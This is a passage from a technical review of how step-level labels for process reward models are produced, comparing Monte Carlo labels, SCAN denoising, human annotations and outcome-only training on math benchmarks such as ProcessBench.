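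Ding and colleagues report a higher average for SCAN than for human labels, but most of the lead comes from grade-school problems, the easiest part of the benchmark, where SCAN scored 80.9 and human labels 68.2. On the two hardest parts, SCAN scored 45.9 and 44.2, while human labels scored 50.7 and 44.3. On Omni-MATH, SCAN located more errors but also raised many more false alarms. These results fit a method that learns mainly from problems its sampling model finds easy.

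### Do steps with very low success rates have the wrong label?

The hard rule calls a step good even if only one of 16 continuations succeeds. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such steps behave like flipped labels. They used 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 continuations per step, and trained models on different quarters of the data. A model trained on solutions that mixed good and bad steps scored 64.7 for finding errors. A model trained on the solutions with the lowest success rates scored 64.2, although its data had slightly more steps marked as bad. The researchers attribute the difference to false "good" labels.

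Their other results make this less convincing. Training on the quarter of the data with the lowest success rates still gave a better score than training on a random quarter, which gave 63.4. And if steps with one success in 16 were mostly wrong, marking them as bad should have raised the score of a model trained on all the data. But requiring at least two successes lowered it from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring three lowered it to 63.0. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a stricter rule also marks correct steps on hard problems as bad. Their theory doesn't settle the matter, because it defines a step as reliable if its success rate is high enough, whether or not the step is correct.

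So a very low success rate is a reason to distrust a label, but not to reverse it. The researchers apply this by ranking solutions by how evenly they mix good and bad steps, multiplied by the average success rate of the good steps. A model trained on the top 10% of solutions scored 65.5, slightly more than one trained on the full dataset and 2.6 points more than one trained on a random 10%.

### Training without step labels

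The errors raise the question of whether Monte Carlo labels are worth having. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, threw them away. They took the Math-Shepherd dataset, kept only whether each final answer was correct, and trained a model on the assumption that a solution fails if and only if at least one step is wrong. The model gives the solution up to each step a probability $p_t$ of containing an error. A weighted average then predicts whether the final answer is wrong:

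$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps with higher error probabilities get more weight, and lowering α widens the difference. A step with an error probability of 0.9 gets about twice the weight of a step with 0.1 at α = 1, and 55 times the weight at α = 0.2. Using only the highest probability would match the assumption exactly, but a model trained this way learned to judge the finished solution and gave every earlier step the same useless score.

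With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. Models trained on the discarded Monte Carlo labels scored 27.8, or 29.1 with SCAN's denoising, so on this data, discarding the step labels worked better than using them. Denoising added only 1.3 points here, which suggests that SCAN's much higher score in the table above is due in large part to its choice of problems and sampling models.

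The method's assumption fails when a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, or makes a mistake and later corrects it. To see how much was lost by not knowing where the errors were, Jia, Fang and colleagues also trained a model on solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, using the human step labels only to decide whether each whole solution was sound. This model performed nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. They report the best of several values of α, which slightly overstates the method's performance, but the experiment suggests that reliable labels for whole solutions can be more useful than unreliable labels for individual steps.

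### Human labels today

Recent work still ranks human step labels above raw Monte Carlo labels for finding errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that automatic labels can be worse than both human labels and language model judgments, and that filtering by agreement helps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. But these annotations no longer have to come from people, since the best model in the table learned from labels on which sampling and a language model judge agreed. Human labels are increasingly used to evaluate other labels.

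Human labels also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues found that even when physicists and AI reviewers both found an error in a solution to a hard physics problem, they named the same first wrong step only 51.4% of the time. Lightman and colleagues' annotators could see the correct final answer, and only about 14% of the solutions they labelled reached it, so they usually knew there was a mistake before they had found it. That may have made them quicker to mark a doubtful step as wrong.

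Monte Carlo labels avoid one source of disagreement, because a program applies the same standard to every final answer. Their errors are also less uniform than those of a preference label, because the sampling error is separate for each step and averages out over many solutions. But Monte Carlo labelling tends to mark steps as good when the model can recover from them. Like a bias that all annotators share, this error does not average out.

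A wrong answer in the answer key is the closest equivalent of a misclick, which affects a whole pair of responses at once. When the key is wrong, continuations from correct steps count as failures, so the hard rule will probably mark the first step as bad, however good the reasoning. Ding and colleagues seem to have run into this when they added machine-written problems to their training data. Performance fell significantly, and they suspect that many of the problems were unsolvable or had incorrect reference answers.
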